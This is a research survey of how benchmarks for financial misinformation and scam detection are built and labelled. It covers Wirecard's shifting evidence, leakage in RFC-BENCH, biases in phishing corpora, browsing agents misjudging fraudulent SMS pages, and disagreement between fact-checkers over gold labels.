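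The evidence about Wirecard changed within a week in June 2020. On 18 June, the company disclosed in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that its auditor could not find sufficient evidence for cash in trust accounts. The Macau Daily Times reported that two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money denied any dealings with Wirecard, and that one of them said a document bore forged signatures. On 22 June, Wirecard conceded in its *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that €1.9 billion it had reported as an asset probably did not exist. Fortune (2020) reported that the shares had lost almost 90% of their value in less than a week and that BaFin's head called the situation "a complete disaster".

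A benchmark that included the claim "Wirecard has published false accounts" would probably have recorded these labels:

| Date | Weighing all the public evidence | Going by official statements alone |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | NEI | refuted |
| October 2019 | NEI | refuted |
| 18 June 2020 | NEI, leaning towards supported | NEI |
| 22 June 2020 | supported | supported |

Under AVeriTeC's labels, "conflicting evidence" would also have been an option in 2019. Even on 22 June, "supported" would apply only to this claim. The missing €1.9 billion did not prove the original allegation about contracts in Asia, and no court had convicted anyone.

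The company's statements were poor evidence in 2019 but very good evidence in June 2020, when it admitted something that ruined it. Labellers therefore have to check whether a company is denying misconduct or admitting it. A rule to ignore everything companies say about their own misconduct would discard the admissions too.

The label also needs a date. If a benchmark allows only evidence from before the claim was made, as AVeriTeC does, the correct label for the February 2019 claim will always be NEI. A current model's training data probably covers the collapse, so the model would answer "supported" and be marked wrong.

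### Financial claims from fact-checkers' archives

*Fin-Fact* (Rangapur, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known financial dataset, avoids some of these problems because journalists had already judged every claim in it. Its 3,369 claims were selected from PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org using financial keywords. Of these, 1,262 are labelled true, 1,462 false and 645 "not enough information" (NEI). Each claim comes with the journalists' evidence and often an image.

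Keywords are a loose filter. Most of the claims concern the economy, budgets, income, taxes or debt, so the set is closer to political fact-checking than to questions about particular companies. Some are barely financial, such as whether a billboard in Missouri showed Donald Trump beside a quotation from the Gospels. Liu and colleagues went through 1,788 Snopes items, some from Fin-Fact and some found with their own keywords. Their annotators judged only 502 to be financial, even under a broad definition that included a claim about Monica Lewinsky's net worth. They also found that many of Fin-Fact's Snopes "claims" were article headlines, often questions or incomplete statements, so they took the original wording from the articles.

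In a 2024 revision of their paper, Rangapur and colleagues report an F1 of 0.76 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.44 for Gemini Pro. (The Claude and Gemini scores are from the paper's table; its text swaps them.) When they asked GPT-4 Vision whether each claim was true, F1 was 0.45, rising to 0.49 when the model was also given the image. Some of the images had the word "SCAM" stamped across them, and the models sometimes cited the stamp in their explanations. GPT-4 Vision mistook the stamp on a fake Amazon raffle for a warning from the phone's security system. At least part of the benefit of the images may therefore come from stamps that reveal the verdict.

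The 2025 Financial Misinformation Detection challenge, a competition for research teams, reused Fin-Fact. Liu and colleagues report that one team had GPT-4 write evidence for the claims and then trained a small Llama model on it, while another team retrieved evidence with search engines. Both methods have a weakness, because evidence written by GPT-4 is either recalled from its training data or made up, and a search for an old PolitiFact claim may well find PolitiFact's own article.

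FinDVer, a 2024 set of 2,400 examples, instead tests statements against companies' financial reports. Experts wrote statements that follow from a report, then altered some so that they no longer follow. Liu and colleagues gave models the reports and tested them on a sample of 500 examples. GPT-4.1 (2025) was 83% accurate and the open model Qwen3 32B (2025) was 85% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The test measures whether a model can read accounts, so a model would be marked correct for confirming the cash that Wirecard falsely reported.

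### Altered news with nothing to compare it with

In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot false financial news without looking anything up. They collected Yahoo Finance headlines and summaries about 223 listed US companies, published between April and December 2025, and had GPT-4.1 alter them in one of four ways. It changed a number, reversed the direction of the news, exaggerated the tone or substituted a different cause. A financial analyst corrected the results, and two annotators checked whether each alteration followed the rules. The annotators agreed on 96% of the changed numbers but only 85% of the exaggerations, where it is harder to say when strong wording becomes false. The finished set, RFC-BENCH, has 1,826 pairs of original and altered paragraphs.

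All 14 models performed close to chance when they were shown one paragraph and asked whether it was true. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored highest, at 53.6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 45.7%. When GPT-5.2 was shown both versions of a paragraph, it correctly named the type of alteration 96.8% of the time. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept a plausible text unless they have something to compare it with. The gap between the scores is weaker support for this than it looks, because the model does not have to decide which paragraph is false in the paired test.

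The chance-level results also have a simpler explanation. In one pair, Hilton's shares rose 11.2% since the last earnings report in the original and 0.6% in the altered version. Neither text shows which figure is right, so the sensible verdict without evidence is "not enough information" (NEI), which the test does not allow.

It is therefore odd that some systems score above 95%. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, describe the winning entry in a competition that used RFC-BENCH. They call the task "fundamentally intractable" for a reader who has not seen the original, and give the Hilton pair as an example. Yet further training on the competition's data raised their Qwen2.5 models' accuracy from about 50% to about 95%, and the smallest, with half a billion parameters, reached 96%. Their final system scored 95.4% and 96.3% on the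 two official test sets, while GPT-4.1 with two worked examples scored 55% and 57%.

The models' mistakes were concentrated on stories of which neither version had appeared in training. This suggests that the models may have relied on memory of the stories, rather than on subtle signs of manipulation in the language, as Hoang and Nguyen think they did. Hoang and Nguyen split the data at random, so for many test paragraphs the other version of the same story was probably in the training set. A model trained on the real Hilton story can reject the 0.6% version from memory. It might also have learned to recognise the rewriting style of GPT-4.1, which produced the false paragraphs. These small models are in effect claim-only baselines, and scores this high suggest that the benchmark has a leak. A fairer test would keep both versions of a story on the same side of the split.

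### Verdicts that shift with the investor in the prompt

Whether a company recalled a product or reported a loss does not depend on who is judging the claim. Liu and colleagues tested whether models give the same verdict when the prompt assigns them different roles. From their 502 financial claims, they selected the 144 of worldwide interest, 121 false and 23 true, and gave them to 22 models from 2025 and earlier. Each model judged the claim alone, then again after a description such as "you are a retail investor". Some descriptions added a habit of mind, such as following the crowd, either stated outright or implied by a short story about friends who had made money.

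Without any description, the models were much better at recognising false claims (an average F1 of 0.90) than true ones (0.49). When the description implied an investor who follows the crowd, F1 on true claims fell by 0.18 on average and F1 on false claims rose by 0.02, so the models became more inclined to call claims false. The effect varied widely between models. Five of the smaller ones, including Qwen3 14B, no longer recognised any true claims, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by 0.13.

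The experiment included only 23 true claims, so two or three changed verdicts can noticeably move a model's score. The prompt also included an instruction to take the scenario into account, and some models may have been playing the investor as instructed. Someone who mentions in passing that they are new to investing might see a smaller effect. Still, the experiment shows that a score from a bare prompt may not hold when the prompt also includes information about who is asking.

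### Small firms, fake shops and investment offers

None of these sets contains much about the companies people most need help with. RFC-BENCH covers only listed US companies, and its makers told annotators not to introduce legal accusations or invented events, so it contains nothing like the allegations against Wirecard. Liu and colleagues set aside 358 of their 502 financial claims as regional. Following their guidelines, they kept claims about multinational companies and global brands and dropped those about firms that matter mainly in one country. Fin-Fact includes a few consumer offers, such as the Amazon raffle, but these are mostly hoaxes that use a famous name. The overview of the field in *MFMDQwen* (2026) mentions no set devoted to online shops or investment offers.

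The gap probably reflects where labels come from. Fact-checkers seldom look at a shop with 300 customers. It may have no published accounts or press coverage, and its own website may be the only detailed source about it. Many investment offers also reach people as private messages, which researchers collect and label separately.

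## How are sets of scam messages built and labelled?

Most scam messages are private, and so are most of the ordinary messages a test needs for comparison. Researchers use messages that other people have published or are willing to share, so the scam and legitimate messages in a test set usually come from different sources.

Phishing emails imitate a bank, employer or other trusted sender to steal money or passwords. The standard source for them is the Nazario corpus, which Jose Nazario picked by hand from his own inbox, according to *Phishing Codebook* (2024). Fake web pages often come from feeds such as PhishTank, which publishes verified phishing addresses. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) notes that researchers frequently add legitimate sites from other public sources. Legitimate email is harder to get. *Catching the Phish* (2019) combined the Nazario emails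 with legitimate email from SpamAssassin, a collection for testing spam filters, and then with email from 158 employees of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, found that Nazario and SpamAssassin were the most popular sources of phishing and legitimate email.

Most widely used email sets date from before 2010, according to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025). The paper also cites an experiment in which classifiers trained on old emails lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on newer ones written by a language model. More recent sets draw on victims' reports, screenshots posted online, examples in news stories and police warnings, and dialogues written by models. Victims can only report scams they noticed, and public warnings tend to show typical cases, so both probably leave out some of the scams that are hardest to detect.

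### Learning the source instead of the fraud

As with sets of claims, a classifier can score well by recognising where the items came from, such as Enron. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 53,973 emails from three public sets. It was 95.4% accurate on unseen emails from the same sets. The words it weighted most heavily as signs of a legitimate email included "enron", "vince" (presumably an employee) and "houston", where Enron had its head office. The signs of phishing included "med" and "medication", so some of the "phishing" was probably ordinary spam for pills. Neither list would help much in judging whether an email is really from a bank.

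The test may be easy even for a chatbot that has never trained on such a set, because a 25-year-old memo about a meeting doesn't look much like a scam.

Model-written conversations can also be too easy to classify. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*, used four sets of synthetic dialogues, some fraudulent and some ordinary. A small neural network trained on these sets reached an F1 above 0.99 on all four, and another classifier made no mistakes on one of them. Real calls are unlikely to be so easy to sort. The scores may be this high because the models that wrote the dialogues had different instructions for the two kinds, which left traces in the wording.

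One remedy is to limit how much any one source contributes and give each scam a legitimate counterpart. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) did both, pairing its hardest phishing messages with near-identical legitimate ones. Its main source, a public collection of 365,448 emails, had 12,477 label conflicts, presumably copies of the same message with different labels. The researchers resolved these by majority vote.

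Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, built a whole set from pairs of emails to staff at an invented energy company. GPT-5.2 wrote each pair, one legitimate email and one phishing email, on the same subject and in a similar tone. For example, both might be about a payroll change, but only the phishing email would ask for unnecessary personal details. Some of the legitimate emails deliberately contain links, deadlines or outside senders, which makes them hard benign cases. Thirty people with brief training recognised 89% of the legitimate emails and 75% of the phishing ones. Each additional suspicious feature in a legitimate email cut the odds that they would recognise it as legitimate by about a third.

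Pairing removes differences in subject but can leave others. A classifier trained on the senders and text of these emails was 96% accurate, compared with 82% for the people. Outside senders account for 74% of the phishing emails and only 18% of the legitimate ones, so the sender's address alone is a strong clue. The set is also small, with 146 emails. Winokur and colleagues started with 169 and removed 23, some because the clues were contradictory and some because the sender and link looked plausibly legitimate in an email labelled phishing. Removing them makes the labels clearer, but real inboxes contain such emails.

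According to *PhreshPhish* (2025), most public datasets of phishing websites either lack a proper test set or have test pages that overlap heavily with the training pages. Their share of phishing pages is also often far higher than in real use.

### Nine models on messages that people were unsure about

Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, collected 2,742 messages and posts from three sources. They took posts from early 2024 from a Reddit forum where people ask "Is this a scam?", and ran text recognition on the attached screenshots. They searched Google Images for phrases such as "fake delivery SMS". They also recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to send in screenshots of legitimate messages. Annotators labelled each item "scam", "clean" or "uncertain".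 They used "uncertain" for messages that even an expert could not judge without more information, such as the sender's address.

| Source | Scam | Clean | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 716 | 118 | 436 |
| Google Images | 300 | 151 | 164 |
| Mechanical Turk | 279 | 376 | 202 |

In the last row, the participants were supposed to send legitimate messages, yet the annotators labelled a third of the messages scams and fewer than half clean. Perhaps some participants ignored the instructions or sent messages that had fooled them, or perhaps the annotators misjudged legitimate messages. Topcuoglu and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed, so the cause is hard to determine. The scams and clean messages also come largely from different sources, with 78% of the scams from Reddit and Google and 58% of the clean messages from Mechanical Turk. The Reddit items may include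 the poster's description of what happened, which would be missing if someone pasted only the message into a chatbot.

The nine models all date from 2023 and 2024. They are GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), four Llama models and two from Mistral. The main prompt simply asked for one of the three labels. Each model answered five times, and its most common answer counted. These are some of the results, with a program that always answers "scam" for comparison:

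| Model | Accuracy | Recall, scam | Recall, clean | Recall, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 64.1% | 92.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 87.8% | 32.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 91.9% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.3% | 82.9% | 11.0% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.2% | 98.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 58.5% | 11.5% | 57.0% |
| Always "scam" | 47.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

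Llama 3 8B is barely better than the program, for nearly the same reason. GPT-4 Turbo is more cautious than quick to raise an alarm. Its precision and recall imply that it called only about 96 of the 2,742 messages clean, but it often answered "uncertain" instead. It therefore did not necessarily raise a false alarm on the 89% of clean messages it failed to identify.

Other prompts changed these results. One listed 12 common signs of a scam, such as urgency and requests for unusual forms of payment. With this list, GPT-4 Turbo correctly labelled 57% of clean messages, up from 11%, and its accuracy rose to 63%. Perhaps the list led the model to answer "clean" when none of the signs was present. The same list slightly lowered o1's accuracy. Asking for the best argument on each side before the verdict also helped some models and hurt others. When a fourth prompt added safety ratings for the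 links in a message, GPT-4 Turbo caught only about one scam in ten. The best result overall was 65.3%, from Llama 3.1 70B when given ten labelled examples.

Topcuoglu and colleagues also trained three smaller models on up to 400 examples of each label and tested them on 300 others. BERT, a small model from 2018, had an accuracy of 59%, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 55% and Mistral 7B at 54%. They then compared the trained BERT with Llama 3.1 70B, which they had not trained on the examples, on 59,991 messages belonging to a security company. BERT's accuracy fell to 39%, while Llama's was 60%, almost the same as before.

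They conclude that large language models cope better with unseen scams. The result fits that conclusion, but there are other possible explanations. They did not hold back particular types of scam from training, so the company's messages may contain familiar scams in an unfamiliar format. The company's annotators may also have used "uncertain" differently. About 52% of the company's messages are scams, so always answering "scam" would have scored well above BERT and come within eight points of Llama. The comparison did not include a large model with the same training, which might have done better than either.

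### Following a text message to its web page

Many text messages cannot be judged without opening the link. *FraudSMSWalker* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents (models that can operate a web browser) on 699 text messages and the pages they lead to. Of the messages, 332 are fraudulent and 367 are legitimate; 381 are in Chinese and 318 are in English. The researchers started from web pages that a security search system had found, then matched each page with a real text message or a report of one, edited to remove private details.

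All web addresses were hidden, because a model that recognises a courier's real domain does not need to read the page. Many of the legitimate pages have login forms or payment boxes, which makes them harder to tell apart from scams. A case is therefore labelled as fraud only if the message and the page together show deception, for instance if a text about a parcel leads to a page that collects bank passwords.

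To check the labels, two people labelled 140 cases separately and agreed on 96% (kappa 0.92). After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched the published ones in 98% of cases. They could read private notes about each case that the agents could not, so this agreement doesn't show how well people would do with only the agents' evidence. They judged that 96% of the cases still contained useful evidence with the addresses hidden.

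The agents opened the live pages and had to answer whether each case was fraud:

| Agent (models current in mid-2026) | Accuracy | Scam recall | Benign recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.9% | 84.0% | 21.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 49.5% | 89.8% | 13.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49.4% | 90.1% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 47.9% | 79.2% | 19.6% |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 47.5% | 69.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 84.3% | 12.8% |
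| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 46.4% | 64.2% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 Thinking | 42.1% | 65.4% | 21.0% |

All nine agents were less accurate than a program that always answered "benign", which would have been right 52.5% of the time. Every agent wrongly flagged more than two thirds of the legitimate cases, often because of a login form or payment box.

Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to check, from each agent's record, whether what the agent had seen supported its verdict. This judge was not shown the gold labels, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 315 records. The share of supported verdicts ranged from just under 10% to 32%, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For eight of the nine agents, more than 63% of all cases ended in an unsupported verdict of fraud. For Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro it was 85%, nearly every fraud verdict it gave. Claude Sonnet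 4.6 gave no unsupported fraud verdicts by the judge's count, but only 14% of its verdicts passed the judge's check overall, and in half of the cases it reasoned about web addresses that it could not see. Correct verdicts were often unsupported too. Qwen3.6-Plus gave 300 verdicts that were correct but unsupported, and only 56 that were both correct and supported.

It would be easy to conclude that agents call everything fraud, but a second experiment complicates this. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-Plus saved copies of the pages' text and forms instead of the live pages:

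| Qwen3.6-Plus | Scam recall | Benign recall |
|---|---|---|
| Live pages, addresses hidden | 84.0% | 21.0% |
| Saved pages, addresses hidden | 29.8% | 83.1% |
| Saved pages, addresses shown | 75.9% | 26.2% |

The model missed most of the fraud and cleared most of the legitimate cases when it was given saved pages without their addresses. Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing the two settings directly, but such a large reversal suggests that something about the live pages caused many of the false alarms. One possible cause is that some pages had disappeared or failed to load, which agents sometimes took as evidence of fraud. Showing the addresses also made the model more suspicious, because it treated unfamiliar domains as a warning sign even when the business was real. The low benign recall in the main test is therefore partly due to how the agents reached the pages, and may not apply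 when someone pastes a message and its link into a chatbot.

### Labels drawn from victims' reports

The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American non-profit that handles complaints about companies, runs a website called Scam Tracker where people describe scams they have encountered. Several recent datasets rely on it. These datasets are meant for studying how scams work and contain no legitimate messages, so researchers cannot use them to measure false alarms.

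*PsyScam* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) labels scam reports by the psychological techniques the scammers used. The reports were collected from six platforms, and the 1,126 chosen for labelling came from the Better Business Bureau and two smaller trackers in California and Wisconsin. The nine techniques include authority, urgency, fear ("You will be arrested!"), "phantom riches" (the promise of a windfall) and social proof (pointing to what other people have done).

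A language model first read each report and listed the techniques it found, with a quotation for each. Two people then checked the list independently and settled disagreements by discussion or with the help of a third person. Ma and colleagues say that the model often listed too many techniques but rarely missed one, so the checkers concentrated on removing errors. This saves time, but a checker who starts from a finished list may overlook techniques that are missing from it. The paper gives no agreement coefficient.

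RoBERTa, a small model related to BERT, reached an F1 of 0.87 at naming the techniques after training on part of the set. GPT-4.1-mini (2025) reached 0.77 and Qwen3 30B (2025) reached 0.53 without that training. These scores measure how well a model reproduces this labelling scheme. They are weak evidence of how well it recognises scams, because honest messages use the same techniques. For example, a bank's real fraud alert uses both authority and urgency.

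*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracks how scams develop over time. It started with 177,989 BBB reports from February 2024 to November 2025. GPT-4o-mini picked out the 25,402 that described a back-and-forth between scammer and victim, and further filtering left 11,573. Another model, MiniMax-2.5, divided each report into first contact, engagement and termination, the stage at which the scammer asks for money or the scam otherwise reaches its critical point. It also labelled the techniques in each round, then reviewed its own work against a checklist.

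Three reviewers with PhD-level training marked 200 of the results for accuracy and structure, with a maximum mark of 8. Their average marks for the final versions were 7.0, 7.5 and 7.6. These averages don't show how closely the reviewers agreed on individual results, and Sun and colleagues give no kappa for the reviewers. The paper's kappa of 0.77 measures agreement between GPT-4o-mini and one person on whether a predicted scammer action matched a real one.

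In the first test, a model reads the conversation so far and estimates the risk that the next move begins the final stage. Sun and colleagues score the estimates by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a moment just before the final stage than to an earlier one, so guessing scores 50%. Four language models from 2024 and 2025, including Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored between 63% and 70%. BERT scored 83% after training. But a formula that used only the round number scored 78%, because most conversations have three to five rounds. The "rounds" are a model's summary of what a victim remembered, and a real romance scam can take months, so counting messages would work much worse in practice.

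In the second test, the model must predict the scammer's remaining actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) predicted 79% of them when it could list any number of actions and 64% when it had to list exactly as many as remained. Some of the higher score therefore came from making more guesses.

### When the right label is unclear

Marketing messages are a common source of doubt about labels. Chakravorty and colleagues tested their classifiers on a made-up email that offered 50% off for one weekend and urged the reader to click. Both classifiers called it phishing with more than 90% confidence, which the researchers counted as a mistake. But the email names no shop and shows no web address. The same words could come from a real shop or from a fake one that takes payment and delivers nothing, so the email counts as legitimate only because the researchers decided it was.

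A clumsy message from a real firm can also be hard to label. Suppose a dentist's new booking system sends "Pls confirm you're apointment" from an unknown number, with a shortened link. An annotator who sees only the text might reasonably choose "scam" or "uncertain", but someone who can phone the dentist would choose "legitimate". They disagree because the first is judging the text alone, while the second knows what the sender was doing. An annotator who can't tell from the text can choose "uncertain" under Topcuoglu and colleagues' scheme, but has to pick a side in a test with only two labels.

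A single label for a whole conversation doesn't show when the fraud became detectable. In an invented example, a stranger texts "Hi Anna, still on for Saturday?", apologises for the wrong number, chats pleasantly for several days and recommends a trading platform in the tenth message. If the whole conversation is labelled "scam", a model that flags it at the first message is marked correct, although nothing in that message is evidence of fraud. A model that treats every wrong number as a scam would therefore do very well on a set labelled this way.

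Hossain and colleagues give each dialogue a single label and compare it with the highest scam score that any pair of turns receives, so one suspicious-looking exchange can decide the verdict. A long, innocent conversation is more likely than a short one to contain such an exchange. Sun and colleagues estimate the point at which each scam becomes recognisable. They train a classifier on GPT-4o-mini's judgements and use it to set where the second test begins. This is more realistic, but the starting point then depends on a model's judgement. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a bank asks a customer about a suspicious payment. They trained their system to give no verdict until the customer says something revealing, because the first turns are often only greetings and identity checks.

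A scam report is only one person's account of what happened. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* includes one from a person who was trying to track a parcel and filled in an online form that asked for a refundable $5 deposit. The company then charged them $65 for a subscription and would not refund it. Scam Tracker lists this as "phishing", but readers can't tell from the report alone whether it was fraud or a real service with badly explained terms.

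Some reports do not seem to describe scams. Sun and colleagues quote one filed as phishing, with a loss of $60,000, that appears to be a complaint about a child welfare agency. In another, filed as identity theft, the writer says only that they were not paid for some work. Filters remove many of these reports. Ma, Yanai and colleagues used a small language model to discard business disputes, such as undelivered purchases, and found none wrongly discarded or kept among the 100 reports they checked by hand. But filters and human checkers both have only one side's account, so a detailed and sincere complaint about an honest company could pass. Keeping only cases that a court or a bank had confirmed would make the labels more reliable, but it would probably exclude most small losses, including the $65 one.

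## How often are gold labels disputed or wrong?

The label on the $65 parcel-tracking complaint rests on one person's account. Labels on public claims are usually better supported, because a professional has investigated the claim and published the reasons. Still, two fact-checking organisations rating the same claim choose different ratings at least a quarter of the time, though they almost never contradict each other outright. Researchers who re-examined 1,749 benchmark items judged about 1 in 15 labels wrong and about 1 in 11 items too ambiguous for a single label.

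### When two organisations check the same statement

Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". Lee and colleagues report that Lim collected 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post of statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets. The two organisations agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but less often on statements in between.

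An early version of Lim's study made headlines in 2017 by reporting that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, checked the tables and found no statement that one organisation had called true and the other false. Lim had split each five-step scale in two, so ratings only one step apart could count as opposites. For example, four statements that PolitiFact rated "mostly false" got two Pinocchios from the Post. Benchmark makers who reduce a scale to two labels, as Saju and colleagues did, face the same problem.

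A later comparison is much larger. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, took the articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022, more than 10,000 from each. A program looked for claims that both had checked and found 749. The ratings were the same for 521 of them. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

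| Reason | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has extra ratings | 98 | "Miscaptioned" or "satire", which PolitiFact does not use |
| Different focus | 59 | Congress gave itself a 21% pay raise: "false" at Snopes, "mostly false" at PolitiFact because office budgets had risen |
| Not really the same claim | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot, against only one person died that day |
| Different timing | 13 | The rapper DMX had a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack: "unproven" on 9 April 2021, "false" on 12 April |
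| Contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship |

In the last case, Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes took this to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it mostly false.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement between the archives is high, with one real contradiction in 749 claims. But a scoring program compares labels and ignores explanations. Without the 57 pairs that were not the same claim, 171 of the remaining 692 claims (25%) would have a rating that depends on which archive supplied it. Merging "false" with "mostly false" and "true" with "mostly true" removes only 35 of the original 228 differences.

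The true share of differing ratings may be higher. The matching program compared wording, and when Lee and colleagues tried it on Lim's hand-matched statements, a quarter of its matches were wrong. By their account, they manually checked only the pairs with differing ratings to verify that both claims were the same. Some of the 521 agreements may therefore be between different claims that both happened to be false. If a quarter of them are, the share of differing ratings rises to about 30%.

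*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's and the Post's ratings of statements that Donald Trump made as president. The two almost always agreed that a statement was false or misleading, but their ratings of how false it was correlated only moderately (0.45, where 1 would be perfect). The two agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but for those it rated "half true", the number of Pinocchios the Post gave looked random. The Post gave Trump's claim to have won environmental awards the maximum of four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land.

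The Post and PolitiFact appear to agree on what is false partly because the Post's database lists only false and misleading statements, so any statement the Post found accurate would be missing. About 35% of PolitiFact's "half true" statements are missing, compared with about 20% of those it rated lower, and the Post may have judged some of the missing statements more favorably than PolitiFact did. The 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true are better evidence of agreement, since only one of them is on the Post's list.

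### Does every statement have a single verdict?

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that fact-checkers often give a single verdict on claims that don't have one. Fact-checkers rate a politician's sentence that contains several facts as if it contained one, and they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted event. Uscinski and Butler think fact-checkers who do either are assuming that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them.

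Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and had generalised from anecdotes without measuring how common the faults were. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. The study used political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 elections and, according to Poynter, treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. It therefore avoided the part of the scale where Lim and Markowitz later found most of the disagreement.

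In the rejoinder *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) objected that agreement does not show accuracy, because fact-checkers who shared a political bias would also agree. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about the future or causes.

The later comparisons support Amazeen on the broad question. If most checked statements could not be settled as true or false, two organisations would probably contradict each other more than once in 749 claims. But Uscinski is right that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Fact-checkers read one another's work. For example, PolitiFact's article on DMX cited Snopes's. They can also skip statements they think nobody can settle, so the comparisons cover only statements that both organisations considered checkable.

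Benchmark makers have accepted part of the objection. AVeriTeC's annotators separate the claims in an article and drop predictions. Claims about causes are harder to handle with a rule. For example, "The tax cut created 200,000 jobs" is a single claim about the past, but economists could disagree about it even with plenty of data.

### An audit of 1,749 labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited items from 14 benchmarks. Each item consists of a statement and a document, and the model has to decide whether the document supports the statement. The test has two labels, "attributable" and "not attributable", so it does not distinguish refuted claims from NEI. The audit had four steps:

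1. Llama 3.1 405B read each statement without its document and discarded those that looked ambiguous or impossible to verify, about 42%. Another filter removed statements that nearly copied the document. Seo and colleagues kept 1,749 items, with the two labels about equally common.
2. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each item and gave reasons. At least one of them disagreed with the gold label on about 40% of the items.
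3. GPT-4o-mini, with three different prompts, checked whether the dissenting model's reasons were complete, coherent and justified. This left 344 items.
4. Two of the researchers read each of these and answered two questions: is the model's reasoning correct, and is anything about it debatable?

The two researchers counted a label as wrong if both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, which happened for 117 of the 1,749 items (6.7%). They agreed that the model was wrong in 68 cases and classed the remaining 159 items (9.1%) as ambiguous.

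In 38% of the ambiguous items, the document was incomplete or only implied the answer, for instance by leaving out part of a person's name. In 30%, a word or sentence had more than one reasonable reading. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. About 10% depended on how exact a match had to be, such as whether "1,000" matches "1,000.3".

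Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the original benchmarks. Their first filter had already removed many ambiguous statements, and they read only a fifth of the items, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models accepted. Both limitations make the rates too low. But they also saw a model's argument against the label when they judged each item, which may have swayed them. The rates also vary by source. Only one of 90 items from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was ambiguous, compared with 14 of 100 from ExpertQA, which contains chatbot answers to experts' questions.

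Seo and colleagues then compared models on the original items, on the corrected set without the ambiguous items, and on the ambiguous items alone. These are some of the macro-F1 scores out of 100, with ranks among nine models:

| Model (2024 or early 2025) | Original | Corrected | Ambiguous only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
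| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth, and three larger models each moved up one. Someone using the original labels might have concluded that MiniCheck was as good as o1 and much cheaper.

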